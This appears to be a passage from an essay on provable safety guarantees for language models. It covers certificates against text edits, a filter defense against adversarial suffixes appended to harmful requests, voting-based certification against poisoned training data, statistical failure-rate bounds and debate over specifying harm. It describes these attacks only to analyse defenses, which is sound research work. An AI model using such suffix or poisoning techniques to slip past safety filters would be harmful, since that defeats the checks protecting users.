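The leading American companies don't publish the sizes of their models. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has a trillion parameters, about 8,000 times as many as GPT-2.

### Edited prompts, poisoned data and failure rates

Small changes to a word's vector rarely correspond to a different word, so some certificates cover edits to the text itself. *NLP Verification* (2024) reviews earlier methods for synonym substitutions and word deletions. Insertions are harder because they shift every later word. In *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024), Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni handle such edits by tracking positions.

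One method works at any scale because it treats the model as a black box. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who adds up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request to get it past a filter. The defense removes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to 20, and runs the filter on every version. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. One of these versions is the original request, so the attacker can't hide any request the filter would have caught without the extra tokens.

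For additions at the end, the defense runs the filter 21 times. If the attacker may insert up to three tokens anywhere and the resulting prompt has 103 tokens, it runs the filter about 182,000 times. Shortened prompts can also cause false alarms. For example, removing the last word from the programming question "How do I kill a child process?" leaves a question about killing a child. The guarantee covers only requests that the filter already recognizes as harmful.

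*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) considers an attacker who tampers with the training data. Its method divides the data into separate parts, trains one model on each and has the models vote on the next token, so a poisoned example can affect only one vote.

Suppose 60 of 100 models vote for the right token, 29 for a harmless alternative and 11 for a dangerous one. An attacker has to change at least 16 votes to make any other token win, but 25 to make the dangerous one win. Certifying only against the dangerous token therefore gives a stronger guarantee, but someone has to list the dangerous tokens. Longer answers are harder to certify, because changing one token affects all the later ones.

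Statistical bounds also apply to models of any size. If 10,000 randomly drawn prompts produce no failure, then with 95% confidence the failure rate is below 0.03%. At that rate, a service that answers a billion prompts a day could fail 300,000 times a day. To show with the same confidence that failures are rarer than one in a billion, testers would need to run about three billion prompts without a failure. The bound covers only prompts drawn the same way as the test prompts, so it doesn't cover prompts that an attacker chooses. Someone also has to decide which answers count as failures.

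### Can anyone specify harm?

Proofs about ordinary software have become much easier to produce. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) compares this work with the verification of the seL4 operating system kernel, which took 20 person-years. One of the new proofs shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

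A memory error can be defined exactly, for example as reading outside the space a program has reserved, but nobody has a comparable definition of harmful advice. The same sentence about a lethal dose can help a nurse and endanger someone else, so a formula based only on the text can't distinguish the two cases.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes to define harm by its effects in the world. A world model describes how an AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of an unacceptable outcome. The verifier can check a proposed plan or a simple controller, so nobody has to prove anything about the large network that designed it.

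Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) objects that a proof is about symbols, and that many of the harms people fear happen in systems nobody can model well enough. For example, proving that a machine that makes DNA to order never produces a dangerous virus would require defining "dangerous" in terms of DNA sequences. Whether a sequence is dangerous depends on how the virus would behave in human bodies and spread through a population, which biologists cannot calculate from the sequence.

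The bounds in this proposal inherit any error in the world model. If the true probabilities of outcomes differ from the model's by at most η in total variation, then

true probability of harm ≤ proved bound + η.

If the proved bound is one in a million and η is 1%, the true probability could be just over 1%. Estimating η for a whole society is far harder than proving the bound.

The best reply is that a specification can describe a small set of clearly acceptable actions, without capturing everything people mean by harm. The DNA machine could make only sequences from an approved list, which would replace an impossible prediction with a simple comparison. Engineers already have written limits on voltage, line load and generator output for the power grid in the verification competition, and good models of how these quantities depend on each other. Dalrymple and colleagues can also argue that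 a written model lets people see and criticize its assumptions, which a good record in tests does not.

I find this reply convincing for power grids and only partly so for DNA.

An approved list excludes new sequences, which are often the ones researchers most want to make. The problem is worse for a general-purpose assistant, because people value it for answering questions that nobody has put on a list.
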